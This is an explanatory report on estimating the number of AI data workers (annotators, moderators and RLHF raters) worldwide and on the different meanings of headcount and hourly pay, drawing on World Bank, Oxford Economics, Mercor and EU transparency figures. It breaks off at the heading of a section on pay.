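# How many people label data for AI, and what they are paid

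## Who does this work, and what do a headcount and a pay rate measure?

Data work is paid work in which people prepare, label, filter or check data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of the examples that AI models learn from become usable only after a person has sorted, labelled or corrected them. People also test finished systems and grade their answers. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) describes workers who categorise, label, test and moderate text, images, audio and video, often on temporary terms. No official body counts these workers worldwide. The best-known global estimate, from the World Bank, covers online gig work in general, meaning any paid task or job that people find through a website or app and do entirely online.

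The workers tend to be young and well educated. *Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024), which draws on surveys by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, reports an average age of roughly 27 to 32 in developing countries. Many of those workers had university degrees.

### Annotation, moderation and rating

Data annotation, or data labelling, means adding labels to text, images, audio or video so that a model can learn from them. For a driverless car, an annotator might draw a box around every pedestrian in a frame of street video. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group in Nairobi, began this kind of work in 2017. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, an account of a webinar, she recalls that the early tasks were simple, such as drawing a person or a tree. Later, in every frame, she had to record whether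 the person was a child or an adult and which indicator light was on for each car. By her account, the time required rose from two hours to twenty.

Content moderation means checking material against a platform's rules. For example, a moderator watches a video that a user has reported, decides whether it breaks the rule on graphic violence, and removes it or leaves it up. The platform can then use that decision to help train an automatic filter.

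The newest large category is rating what models produce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater might read two chatbot answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train the model to give answers like the ones raters prefer. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which the data company Scale AI commissioned, reports that raters also correct answers and check them for accuracy, tone and harm.

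Annotation and moderation overlap. Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, told AFP (2025) that labellers had to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and outline them for AI training. This is annotation, but it exposes workers to the same material as moderation does. Workers at the Kenyan operation of the outsourcer Sama labelled violent text for OpenAI so that a chatbot could learn to avoid it, which is both annotation and moderation.

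Researchers also disagree about whether all content moderation counts as data work. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) excludes social media moderators whose decisions do not feed into AI. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, counts moderation as data work. Two careful headcounts could therefore differ because only one includes these moderators.

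The sociologist Antonio Casilli told the WageIndicator audience about a company that sold "smart" surveillance cameras to European supermarkets. In a shared house in Antananarivo, Madagascar, 120 people watched the footage day and night. They were doing the job that the customer believed software was doing, and were hardly labelling anything for a future model. The term "ghost work", from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's 2019 book *Ghost Work*, fits this case. As Muldoon and colleagues quote it, their definition covers "the human labor powering many mobile phone apps, websites, and artificial intelligence systems", which is hard for users to see. The term is wider than data work because it also includes jobs such as answering customers' questions in a chat window.

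### Employees, freelancers and specialists

Outsourcers employ data workers and sell their work to AI and technology companies. Sama in East Africa and CloudFactory in Nepal specialise in AI data. Their staff work under supervisors, and a client can send a faulty batch back for correction. When Muldoon and colleagues visited Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda in 2023, they found that a large share of the workers had been there for at least three to five years. Casilli's team met people at another company whose contracts ran for only one, two or five days.

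Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, are marketplaces. A client posts a batch of microtasks (very small jobs, such as tagging one image), and people with accounts pick them up from wherever they live. The platform treats these workers as independent contractors and they are paid by the piece. Silva writes in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that they are paid only if the client approves the result.

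Specialists usually join for a single project. Scale AI's Outlier platform matches people who have particular knowledge with clients' tasks. For *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, the Reuters Institute interviewed four freelance journalists in Canada, India, Germany and the United States who had taken jobs training AI models.

Many arrangements fall in between. Microsoft has an internal platform that resembles Mechanical Turk, but outside vendors recruit its workers. GIZ reports that in September 2025 Uber began a pilot in 12 Indian cities that lets its drivers label data through the company. A driver who joins does data work for part of the day but would probably still give "driver" as an occupation.

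### From the AI company to the worker

Casilli gives an example of one job passing through several countries. A company in the United States needs data and subcontracts the recruitment of workers to a Chinese platform. That platform passes the job to a Japanese one, which passes it to a Spanish one, which recruits people in France. The workers in France produce the data and send it to the United States.

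This makes the workers hard to count. The American company may know only its first supplier, and each of the three platforms could include the same French worker in the "crowd" it advertises. The client's payment also has to support every firm along the way before any of it reaches the worker.

Outsiders can rarely reconstruct such a chain. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, so her organisation, SOMO, a research group that investigates multinational companies, relied on press reports, union statements and company publications. It found at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it considers the list probably incomplete. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Those three figures add up to 48, which means that many intermediaries must serve more than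 one client. Adding together each client's workforce would therefore count some people more than once.

Confidentiality agreements, which outsourcers in particular require, limit what workers can say. Rani and colleagues found that some workers could not discuss their jobs even with family. Participants in GIZ's African consultation said that managers hand out annotation tasks without explaining what the dataset is for. A worker who is willing to answer a researcher's questions may therefore be unable to name the client or say whether the task was related to AI.

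### Why official statistics miss them

Statistical offices sort jobs using standard lists of occupations, but neither the American list nor the international one has a separate category for people who label data. The American list dates from 2018 and is under review for 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The international list dates from 2008, and *Overview of the progress of work in revising ISCO-08* (Badre, 2023) gives the 2030 round of censuses as the deadline for its replacement. In June 2025, the US Department of Labor approved "AI Data Annotator" as an occupation for apprenticeships (Office of Apprenticeship, *New Apprenticeable Occupation*, 2025). The approval gives employers a basis for training schemes but does not produce a count of these workers.

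Labour force surveys typically ask about work in a single week and are best at recording a person's main job. *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) concludes that they fail to capture online work because it is often a sideline. Among the 914 American annotators on Outlier whom Oxford Economics surveyed, 94% had other professional or academic activities.

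In 2017 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics added survey questions about short jobs that people find through apps, but the questions "did not work as intended" and the bureau replaced them in 2023. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) describes tests of a newer version. Interviewers asked whether people had used an app or website to get paid work, and gave five examples: transport, food delivery, home health care, tutoring and writing computer code. Many of the 17 interviewees thought the list was complete. It did not include data work, although "training AI" was among the kinds of work that people reported in a larger online test. Even a perfect version of the question would miss employees whom outsourcing firms hired in the ordinary way, and everyone outside the United States.

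### Four meanings of "headcount"

That leaves researchers with whatever the platforms publish, which is usually the number of registered accounts. An account is included even if its owner has never done a task. Kässi and colleagues looked at 351 online work platforms and could find the number of registered workers for 162 of them, but only seven had a figure they could find for how many workers had ever worked.

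An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Suppose that a group of platforms has 1,000 registered accounts between them.

The number of unique people is smaller because some people hold accounts on several platforms, which is called multihoming. In the surveys that Kässi and colleagues used, freelancers were active on 1.83 platforms on average. Dividing 1,000 accounts by 1.83 gives about 546 people. The 1.83 figure is unreliable because it comes from a convenience sample of active freelancers. People who signed up once and never came back may well hold fewer accounts, in which case 546 is too low. Account sharing also makes the estimate too low, because two workers can use one profile. In those surveys, 21% of respondents had either passed online work on to other people or used an account that was shared or belonged to someone else.

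Active workers are registered people who work in a given period. If 26% of the 546 are active, 142 remain. The length of the period affects the count. In the online test by Kaplan and colleagues, 213 participants had done app-based work in the past week, and another 30 had done some in the past four weeks but not the past week. Asking about four weeks instead of one made the group about 14% larger. Some studies use a career total instead of a period. Kässi and colleagues label people "full-time" if they have ever completed ten projects or earned $1,000 on a platform, so someone could qualify in one busy month and never work again.

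Full-time equivalents measure labour as total hours worked divided by the hours of one full-time job. If the 142 active workers average 10 hours a week, they work 1,420 hours a week in total, which equals about 36 full-time jobs at 40 hours a week.

So 1,000, 546, 142 and 36 can all be correct counts of the same platforms' workers. Someone asking how many people a new labour law might reach would want 546 or 142, while someone asking how much human work goes into AI would want 36. An outsourcer's payroll is simpler because it already lists people, but when contracts are very short, far more people can work there over a year than on any one day.

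### Four meanings of pay

Hourly pay is a sum of money divided by a number of hours, and published figures differ on both.

The contract rate is what the client pays the outsourcer or platform per hour of work. It also covers managers, offices, software and profit, so it is a poor guide to wages. The advertised rate is the one in the job listing, normally before tax. Take-home pay is what the worker receives per paid hour after tax and deductions, and the deductions can be large. GIZ describes workplaces where people who miss their targets lose bonuses that make up 50 to 70% of their total pay.

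Effective hourly pay is earnings divided by all the hours a person spends on the work, including unpaid waiting, training and rejected tasks. In another invented example, a platform advertises $15 an hour. A worker spends two unpaid hours looking for tasks and taking a qualification test, then does four paid hours. She earns $60 for six hours, or $10 an hour. If the client rejects one hour of her work and doesn't pay for it, her effective pay falls to $7.50 an hour. For piecework, calculating an hourly rate also requires an estimate of how long each task takes.

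Even an accurate hourly figure in dollars means little without a local comparison, such as the legal minimum wage. Appen, a large data-work company, told SOMO that its contributors now receive at least the equivalent of their local minimum, and Scale AI said that its safeguards keep earnings at or above that level. Whether such a statement is true can depend on which hours are counted. If the minimum were $12, the worker who earned $60 would be above it when only her four paid hours are counted ($15 an hour), but below it when all six hours she worked are counted ($10 an hour). She might have no legal claim to the minimum in either case. Experts whom GIZ consulted in South Asia said that classing platform workers as independent contractors puts them outside minimum-wage law.

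The value of a wage also depends on local prices. If a basket of food, rent and transport costs $100 in one city and $40 in another, then $4 in the cheaper city buys as much as $10 in the more expensive one. Economists adjust for this with purchasing power parity, a conversion rate based on what money buys in each place. A wage that looks very low in dollars may therefore be ordinary where the worker lives. It may also be legal and still too little to live on, which is why Fairwork, a research project that rates digital platforms, considers the minimum wage and a living wage separately. Fairwork had assessed four of the vendors on SOMO's list. Silva reports that two of them guaranteed the minimum wage and none guaranteed a living wage.

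## Does the World Bank's figure of 154 to 435 million count AI data workers?

The figure counts online gig workers of every kind, including AI data workers, but does not give a separate number for them. It comes from *Working Without Borders*, a World Bank report by Datta, Chen and colleagues (2023). The total includes people who tag images for AI, along with programmers, logo designers, translators and management consultants who find clients through websites such as Upwork. It excludes employees of outsourcers such as Sama, because the report's definition covers only people who get their work through a platform and are not on the platform's staff.

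The two ends of the range also measure different things. The 154 million are people registered on platforms, while the 435 million are people who, according to a survey, did some online gig work within a year.

### How much of it is data work?

*How Many Gig Workers Are There?*, the chapter of the World Bank report that makes both estimates, includes the survey question. Respondents read that some people find "short, ONLINE tasks or jobs through a website or an app", with a platform handling the payment, and answered yes or no when asked if they had done any such work in the past 12 months. The question does not mention AI or data.

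In a later question, gig workers reported which of eight types of task they were paid for. One type was online microtasks, such as image tagging, text annotation and voice transcription. Datta and colleagues use the answers to show that about 15% of people doing microtasks had a university degree, compared with almost 40% of those in software. They do not break down either headcount by type of task.

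The closest figures to a share of data workers are in the slides for the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*. Platforms that specialise in microtasks make up 9.8% of all the platforms and receive 10% of the web traffic. This doesn't establish that a tenth of the World Bank's range, or 15 to 44 million people, do data work. Traffic includes visits by clients, and a person doing hundreds of tiny tasks may visit a site far more often than a designer with one contract a month. General platforms, which receive 39% of the traffic, also carry some microtasks. Microtasks include work other than data work, such as filling in surveys, and some data workers may be counted in other categories. For example, a translator who corrects chatbot answers might have ticked "writing and translation".

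### The first method: 154 million registered people

The lower figure starts from a list of 545 platforms, compared with 351 in the study by Kässi and colleagues. Datta and colleagues built the list by searching two commercial company databases with 30 keywords, adding lists that earlier researchers had compiled, and checking the websites by hand.

They then looked for the number of registered workers on each platform in websites, press releases and other reports. The chapter gives the coverage as around 60% of platforms and mentions 327 of them, but the technical appendix gives 236 out of 545, or 43%. The report does not explain the difference, which may matter less than it seems because a few large platforms, such as Upwork and Freelancer, account for a very large share of registrations.

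For the remaining platforms, the researchers used a machine-learning model to predict the number of registered workers from visits, unique visitors and a ranking of website popularity. They trained it on four fifths of the platforms with known registrations and tested it on the other fifth. They considered the fit reasonable apart from outliers, but they plotted it on a logarithmic scale, where a platform with twice as many workers as predicted looks only slightly off.

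The known and predicted numbers add up to a total number of accounts. To correct for people who have accounts on several platforms, the World Bank divided this total by 1.83, the same figure Kässi and colleagues used, which its own surveys supported. The result was 154 million people, which implies about 282 million accounts. The surveys also suggested that an average of 1.19 people work from each account. The World Bank says in the chapter that it adjusted for this, but describes only the division by 1.83. If the 154 million leaves out account sharing, including it would raise the figure to 183 million.

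From visits to each platform's website, the World Bank then estimated what share of its registered workers were active:

active share = 0.755 × V × (1 − b) ÷ (1.19 × W ÷ 1.834)

Here V is the number of different people who visit the site in an average month, b is the bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave without doing anything), and W is the number of registered accounts. The 0.755 is the assumed share of visitors who are workers rather than clients, an average from ten platforms. The part after the division sign converts the number of accounts into a number of people.

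Suppose a platform has 1 million accounts, 400,000 visitors a month and a bounce rate of 50%. The first part comes to 151,000 and the second, the number of registered workers, to about 649,000, so 23% of the workers are active. Multiplying 649,000 by that share gives 151,000 again. The number of registrations cancels out unless the share reaches the ceiling of 100%, so "active workers" are the workers who looked around the site that month. Datta and colleagues accept that this includes people who spend a lot of time searching and never win a task.

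The share of registered workers that the formula counts as active also looks oddly high on some platforms, exceeding 80% on 180 of the 503 with traffic data. The World Bank suggests that some of these platforms may keep a small pool of vetted workers who are nearly all busy. Alternatively, its traffic figures may be too high or its registration figures too low.

The chapter gives the worldwide total as 52 million active workers where it presents the formula, but as 60 million in its conclusion, without explanation. The World Bank slides also give 52 million, so that figure is safer to quote.

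### The second method: 435 million people who did some gig work

For the higher figure, the World Bank used RIWI, a survey company that places questionnaires on disused web addresses. People who mistype an address or follow a dead link see a survey invitation instead of an error message, and they are not paid for answering. In 17 low- and middle-income countries, 7,015 people completed the questionnaire, and 956 of them were online gig workers. The last answers came in on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figure does not reflect the hiring of chatbot raters that followed.

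A pilot in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa showed how much the wording mattered. At first, more than half of the respondents in each country said they did gig work. The team stopped and started again with a fuller explanation of the term, and the proportion among completed surveys fell to about 20% in Kenya and Nigeria and 8% in South Africa.

The World Bank then took these steps:

1. It weighted the answers so that the sample in each country matched the country's internet users in age, sex and education. Suitable national data existed for seven of the 17 countries, and regional or global averages filled in for the others.
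2. It multiplied the weighted share of gig workers by the number of internet users in the country.
3. It extended the result to each region using web traffic. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had 17.5 million gig workers by this reckoning and 80.6% of sub-Saharan Africa's traffic to gig platforms. Dividing 17.5 million by 0.806 gives 21.7 million for the region.

The regional totals add up to 412.5 million gig workers, of whom 132.5 million are "main" workers, 173.7 million "secondary" and 106.2 million "marginal", with a small difference due to rounding. Main workers spend more than 20 hours a week on gigs and earn at least a quarter of their income from them, or spend 10 to 20 hours and earn more than half. Marginal workers spend less than 10 hours and earn less than a quarter. All other gig workers are classed as secondary.

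The survey did not cover North America, so the World Bank used a 2016 study by Codagnone, Abadie and Biagi, which had found 44 million registered users on online gig platforms. The Bank assumed that half of them were in the United States and added 22 million, which brought the total to 435 million. This combines registrations from years earlier with a survey count of people who said they had worked. Western Europe appears to be missing, as the regional totals exclude high-income countries.

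### Do the two estimates fit together?

Taken literally, the two estimates mean that far more people worked through platforms in a year (435 million) than were registered on them (154 million). Account sharing could explain a little of that gap. Missing Chinese data explain more. Mainland China supplied only 0.7% of the traffic in the first method, and in January 2022 it recorded less than Hong Kong, which is hardly possible. The World Bank therefore calls the 154 million a lower bound. Even without China, though, the survey total is 283 million, nearly twice the number of registered people.

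The Chinese part of the survey total, roughly 130 to 150 million, is based on 69 gig workers among the 525 people who completed the questionnaire. Even if those 525 were a random sample of Chinese internet users, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 30 million either way.

The respondents were probably not a random sample. Soundararajan and colleagues, whom the World Bank cites, found that the RIWI method reaches too many men, young people and educated people. The World Bank replies that they compared the sample with the whole labour force, whereas its own survey concerns only internet users. That is a fair point, and the weighting corrects for age, sex and education, but it cannot correct for time spent online. People who are online all day are more likely to hit a dead link, and also more likely to work online.

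The World Bank also says its choice of countries could bias the total upward, because it picked places with a lot of online gig work and used them to estimate their neighbours. Survey dropout has the opposite effect. About 20,000 people answered the first question but only 7,015 reached the end, and gig workers were among the most likely to drop out.

The most useful test compares the survey with official labour force data. Vietnam's 2021 labour force survey recorded whether people regularly used the internet for their work. As a benchmark, the World Bank counted self-employed people who did so in occupations similar to online gig work, then applied the Vietnamese proportions to the Philippines. Its estimate of main gig workers was 6% below the benchmark in the Philippines and close to 20% above it in Vietnam. Its estimate of all gig workers was more than four times the benchmark.

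The estimate of 132.5 million main workers is therefore better supported than the 435 million, though the evidence comes from only two countries, and the proportions used for one were taken from the other. Dividing 435 million by four would not correct the total, because labour force surveys miss many side jobs, so some of the gap must come from the survey benchmark being too low.

The World Bank also presents its range as 4.4 to 12.5% of the global labour force. The lower percentage includes all 154 million registered people. Counting only the 52 million active workers would reduce it to 1.5%.

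### Earlier estimates

Older global estimates show the same gap between registrations and work. In 2015 Kuek and colleagues, also at the World Bank, estimated 48 million registered workers from data on five large platforms and treated a tenth of them as active. In 2021 Kässi and colleagues estimated 163 million accounts, or 89 million people. Unusually, Kuek and colleagues separated out microwork, which they put at $0.1 billion of a $2 billion market in 2013, or 5% of revenue. Its share of workers could be quite different.

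| Estimate | Registered | Active | Meaning of "active" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuek and colleagues | 48 million | about 5 million | A tenth of those registered |
| Kässi and colleagues | 163 million accounts, 89 million people | 14 million | Has worked at least once |
| World Bank, web data | 154 million people | 52 million | Visited the site as a worker in a given month |
| World Bank, survey | Not measured | 435 million | Did any online gig work in 12 months |

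Between the second and third rows, the number of registered people rises by about 70%, while the number of active workers almost quadruples. Some of this will be growth during the pandemic, and the World Bank's list of platforms was longer. But the definition of an active worker also became looser. The second row counts only people who had worked at least once, while the third includes people who had just looked around a website, and many of its 52 million may have been looking for work they never found.

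### How gig workers became "data workers"

The World Bank's estimate of the number of gig workers is now cited as a count of AI data workers. Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South Are "the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself"*, an interview from August 2026, includes the trailer of *In the Belly of AI*, a documentary that Antonio Casilli co-wrote. In the trailer, the researcher Milagros Miceli cites the World Bank for "around 150 million data workers and 430 million data workers around the world". Those are the World Bank's numbers, rounded, but the World Bank was counting gig workers. The presenter, Nermeen Shaikh, was more careful, speaking of gig workers and saying that she was not sure how many of them did data work.

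Casilli's own account of the estimate has changed. In *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023), he wrote that it covered both freelancing and microtasking. He raised few objections to the count and mainly disputed the claim that such work promotes economic inclusion. In the 2026 interview, he described the people in the estimate as doing small tasks such as describing an image or transcribing a sentence, which fits only the microtasking part.

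He also told Democracy Now! that he was "a bit suspicious" of the World Bank's estimates, though he believes the numbers are rising because his team's estimates for several countries have gone up and more workers are organising and willing to talk to researchers. But workers could also be more organised and willing to talk because their movement is stronger, even if the workforce hasn't grown. There is some separate evidence of growth, at least up to early 2023. Datta and colleagues report that an index of jobs posted on large English-language platforms rose by 41% from 2016. Clerical and data entry tasks grew from 15% of postings in 2017 to 23% in 2022, which they link to demand for microwork.

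Casilli put the number of workers at "probably 160 million persons in 2021", which the programme's written introduction presents as his estimate of people in data work. He named no source, but the figure is very close to the 163 million that Kässi and colleagues published that year, and his 2023 article shows that he knew the Oxford research group behind their study. If his figure came from that study, it is a count of accounts. These belonged to about 89 million people, including designers and programmers, and only about 14 million had ever worked on the platforms.

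## How many people do AI data work, on narrower counts?

The most specific estimate covers only the United States. In the December 2025 report that Scale AI commissioned, Oxford Economics estimates that about 200,000 people there earned money from data annotation in 2024, and adds 9,000 full-time jobs at annotation companies. As a rough guide to the worldwide number, the industry's revenue could have paid for anywhere from 137,000 to 1.9 million full-time jobs in 2024, depending mainly on the wages assumed.

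### The American estimate

Oxford Economics estimated the number of annotators by combining data from Scale AI with its own estimate of the US market, then reducing the total to allow for people who work on more than one platform. Its methods appendix gives neither Scale's headcount nor the size of the reduction, so outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate. The calculation might work like this, using invented numbers. If 60,000 Americans earned money through Scale and Scale had a quarter of the market, the whole market would have 240,000 earners. If a sixth of those were people counted a second time on another platform, 200,000 would remain.

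The estimate assumes that other companies need about as many people per dollar of revenue as Scale does. A company that hires lawyers and doctors needs fewer, and one that pays a few cents per image needs more. The estimate also has no stated minimum for earnings, so someone who did a single paid task in January 2024 could be one of the 200,000.

The industry's revenue and contribution to GDP suggest that most of these people work part-time. Oxford Economics bases its model on US revenue of $3.8 billion, or $19,000 per person before the companies pay for managers and software or take any profit. It also estimates that the industry contributed $2.1 billion directly to US GDP, a sum that covers pay, profits and taxes. Even if all of that had gone to the 209,000 people, they would have averaged about $10,000 each.

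In October 2025, Oxford Economics asked annotators on Scale's Outlier platform how many hours a week they usually worked. About 30% worked less than 10 hours, and 23% worked 30 or more. Taking the middle of each band gives an average of roughly 20 hours. If all 200,000 people in the estimate averaged that for a year, they would do the work of about 100,000 full-time employees. The $3.8 billion would then come to only $18 an hour for their pay and all other costs. The typical person in the estimate therefore probably worked less than the survey respondents, as might be expected, since regular workers are the easiest to reach.

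Oxford Economics takes the US share of the market, about a third, from market research reports, but American revenue can pay annotators abroad, in Nairobi for example. If much of it does, the average American annotator earns even less than these figures imply.

### How many people do the companies have?

A large pool of experts is a selling point for companies that sell training data. Mercor, a San Francisco company that started in 2023, hires professionals to write and grade training material for AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Mercor has "more than five million experts" in its network.

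Many articles use a much smaller figure of 30,000, which also comes from Mercor. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article by the American journalist Josh Dzieza, gives it as the number of professionals who work on the platform each week. In January, a Mercor spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was the number of contractors hired during 2025, 80% of them in the United States. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, gives it as the number of contractors Mercor pays every day. These three groups are unlikely to be the same size, so 30,000 is probably about the number of people working through Mercor at any one time.

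Two firms that research companies for investors also give figures for Mercor. Sacra describes a pool of over 300,000 professionals, more than 100,000 of whom Mercor has hired at some point. Contrary Research says Mercor had evaluated over 468,000 applicants by February 2025.

| Company | Figure | Date | Who it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | over 468,000 | February 2025 | Applicants evaluated | Contrary Research |
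| Mercor | 30,000 | 2025 | Contractors hired in the year | Fortune |
| Mercor | over 300,000 | undated | Talent pool | Sacra |
| Mercor | over 100,000 | undated | Contractors ever hired | Sacra |
| Mercor | about 30,000 | 2026 | People working each week | 凤凰网 |
| Mercor | over 5 million | November 2026 | "Experts in our network" | Foody |
| Scale AI | over 700,000 | 2026 | Graduates, working or not | 凤凰网 |

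Mercor's accounts rule out regular paid work for all five million people, although Foody's wording implies that all of them are "getting paid" to train AI models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarises a report on the company's finances by The Information, an American technology publication. In June 2026 Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, about two-thirds of which goes to contractors. That is about $1.3 billion a year, or $267 for each of five million people. Shared among 30,000, it is about $44,000 each, which is far more believable for professional work.

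Scale's figure of 700,000 graduates needs similar caution, because it is more than three times Oxford Economics' estimate of how many people earned money from annotation in the United States in 2024, across all companies. Most of the 700,000 therefore probably live in other countries or seldom work. Dzieza's article gives no headcount for Surge AI, another large supplier, which advertises that its workers include lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records.

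Workers don't know how many people do this work either. Dzieza describes teams of professionals at Mercor who role-play an office and produce its emails, meeting notes and forecasts, which other workers then use to test AI models. Members of one team, called Management Consulting World No. 133, could guess from the name that hundreds or perhaps thousands of other people were doing the same thing.

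### Content moderators

GIZ describes India, the Philippines, Kenya and several other countries as major centres of data work. Its overview of these centres gives a size only for the Philippines, where it says tens of thousands of people moderate content for Western platforms. That could mean 20,000 people or 90,000. GIZ cites an earlier author for this figure and describes no method. It also describes no method for its worldwide figure of "millions" of people whose work AI systems rely on.

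Better numbers exist for the European Union. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report regularly on how they moderate content. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the standard form includes the number of moderators and lists in-house staff separately, which is useful because outsourcers employ so many moderators.

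TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), or about one for every 50,000 monthly users. That is 41% fewer than the 6,354 it had in October 2024, although the number rose by 64 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

These EU reports leave out most of the world. They don't count, for example, someone in Manila who checks English-language videos for American users. Adding up the figures can also count the same person twice. INACH, a network of organisations against online hate, compared earlier reports by Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that all of them listed moderators by language, with few people for the smaller languages. A moderator who works in both Czech and Slovak could appear in two rows.

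The reports also don't show which moderators' decisions help to train AI, and Muldoon and colleagues' definition of data work includes only those that do. This matters more as platforms automate moderation. TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. People who label examples for systems like these do data work by any definition, but a count of moderators can easily miss them.

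### How many jobs could the industry's revenue pay for?

Revenue provides a check on worker counts that doesn't depend on lists of workers. Oxford Economics estimated 2024 global revenue from data annotation in two ways. It got $8.2 billion by adding up companies' published revenue, a figure it considers conservative because some important companies don't publish theirs. It got $15.1 billion by averaging the estimates in market research reports.

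Split evenly among the World Bank's 154 million registered online gig workers, that revenue would come to $53 to $98 each for the year, before the companies kept any of it. Among the 52 million whom the Bank treats as active, it would be $158 to $290 each. Annotation can therefore be a meaningful source of income for only a small part of either group.

The following illustrative calculation assumes that half of the revenue goes to workers and that a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year. It uses two wages, which are roughly what workers in Kenya and the United States earned for work on ChatGPT.

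| Assumed pay | Full-time jobs if revenue is $8.2 billion | Full-time jobs if revenue is $15.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
| $15 an hour | 137,000 | 252,000 |

The assumed wage affects the results much more than the choice of revenue estimate does. The real workforce mixes lower- and higher-paid workers, so its size in full-time jobs should fall between the two rows, provided the other assumptions hold. The number of people would be higher. If they averaged 20 hours a week, as the Outlier respondents did, there would be twice as many people as full-time jobs. If workers received two-thirds of revenue, as at Mercor, every figure in the table would rise by a third.

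The revenue estimates leave out data labelling done by technology companies' own staff, because it involves no sale. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Mordor Intelligence that outside suppliers do 69% of data labelling, which would leave almost a third in-house. The revenue estimates probably also leave out contracts for social media moderation, since companies usually sell moderation as a separate service.

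Other factors push the estimates up. Market research reports often include labelling software, and some annotation is automatic. Adding up companies' revenues can also count the same money twice when work is subcontracted. If a client pays a platform $10 million and the platform passes $6 million of it to an outsourcer, the two suppliers' revenues add up to $16 million.

The research firms' estimates differ widely. Lu, who writes for a recruitment software company, also quotes Grand View Research's estimate of $3.77 billion for data collection and labelling in 2024. On the same assumptions, that would pay for only 471,000 full-time jobs at $2 an hour, or 63,000 at $15. This estimate may be too low, since Time magazine reported in 2025 that each leading AI lab was spending around $1 billion a year on data from people. At that rate, four labs would exceed it.

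This kind of calculation can be badly misleading when the wage is wrong. Mercor, which has the firmest revenue figure for 2026, spends $1.3 billion a year on contractors. At $2 an hour, that would pay for more than 330,000 full-time jobs, over ten times the number of people who work through Mercor in a week. Some of those people work only 10 hours a week, according to Fortune.

### Has the workforce grown since 2023?

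Spending on specialists has grown quickly. Contrary Research puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $75 million in February 2025 and $450 million that October. By June 2026 it had reached $2 billion. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and sell to Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

It is much less clear that the number of people has grown nearly as fast. Some time after October 2025, AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported that Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 active contractors. By August 2026, the New York Times was reporting more than $4 million a day, still for 30,000 contractors. Average pay per contractor would have risen from about $50 a day to more than $130. The contractors may have been working longer hours or doing better-paid work, or Mercor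 may have kept using an old headcount.

The range of occupations has widened as well. Dzieza found advertisements for chefs, private detectives, archivists and police sergeants. Many of the new jobs involve writing rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain, which let a model learn from tasks with no single correct result. Applicants are plentiful. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, reported in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per job had risen by 26%. It now has its own programme that matches users with AI training work.

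Casilli doubts that any of this has changed the workforce much. In *Behind every algorithm*, he argues that specialists are "very much in the minority" and that technology companies draw attention to them to impress investors. Most of the people his team meets are still badly paid and do fragmented piecework, but the team does its fieldwork in countries such as Madagascar, Kenya and Brazil, where it is more likely to meet those workers than an American lawyer writing rubrics at home. The revenue calculation is still compatible with his view. If most of the industry's money went on work at $2 an hour, Mercor's 30,000 people would be only 2 or 3% of the total. At $15 an hour, they could be more than a tenth, even allowing for some of them working part-time.

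The Outlier survey also gives him some support, because it suggests that a highly educated workforce does not necessarily do highly specialised work. Of the annotators who answered, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, but the most common fields of work were language (21%), creative writing (18%) and general projects (13%). Biology, mathematics and coding each accounted for 4 to 6%. Only 39% chose subject expertise as one of the most important skills for the work, while 94% chose attention to detail.

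There is less evidence of cuts among general annotators and raters. The largest case in these sources is Musen, a Mercor project. According to AI Productivity, it employed roughly 5,000 people until Mercor abruptly ended it in late 2025. Mercor then offered a similar project at lower pay, so fewer than 5,000 may have lost their work. Dzieza's article describes a writer whose first Mercor project stopped two days after she joined, and who was offered another within about a week. With turnover like this, the end of a project is weak evidence that the workforce is shrinking. TikTok's figures are stronger evidence because they use the same measure at two dates, but they cover only moderators at one company.

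Dzieza thinks the number of people doing data work may keep rising. In a passage that Longreads quotes, he argues that each job will last only until machines can imitate it. Mercor is already investing in an alternative to some human feedback. In July 2026 it announced that it was buying Deeptune, which builds simulated software where AI agents can practise office tasks.

Judging by Mercor's forecasts, revenue will become a poorer guide to the amount of human work. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44% of revenue instead of about two-thirds, so revenue could grow by half without any increase in their total pay.

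## What are data workers paid?

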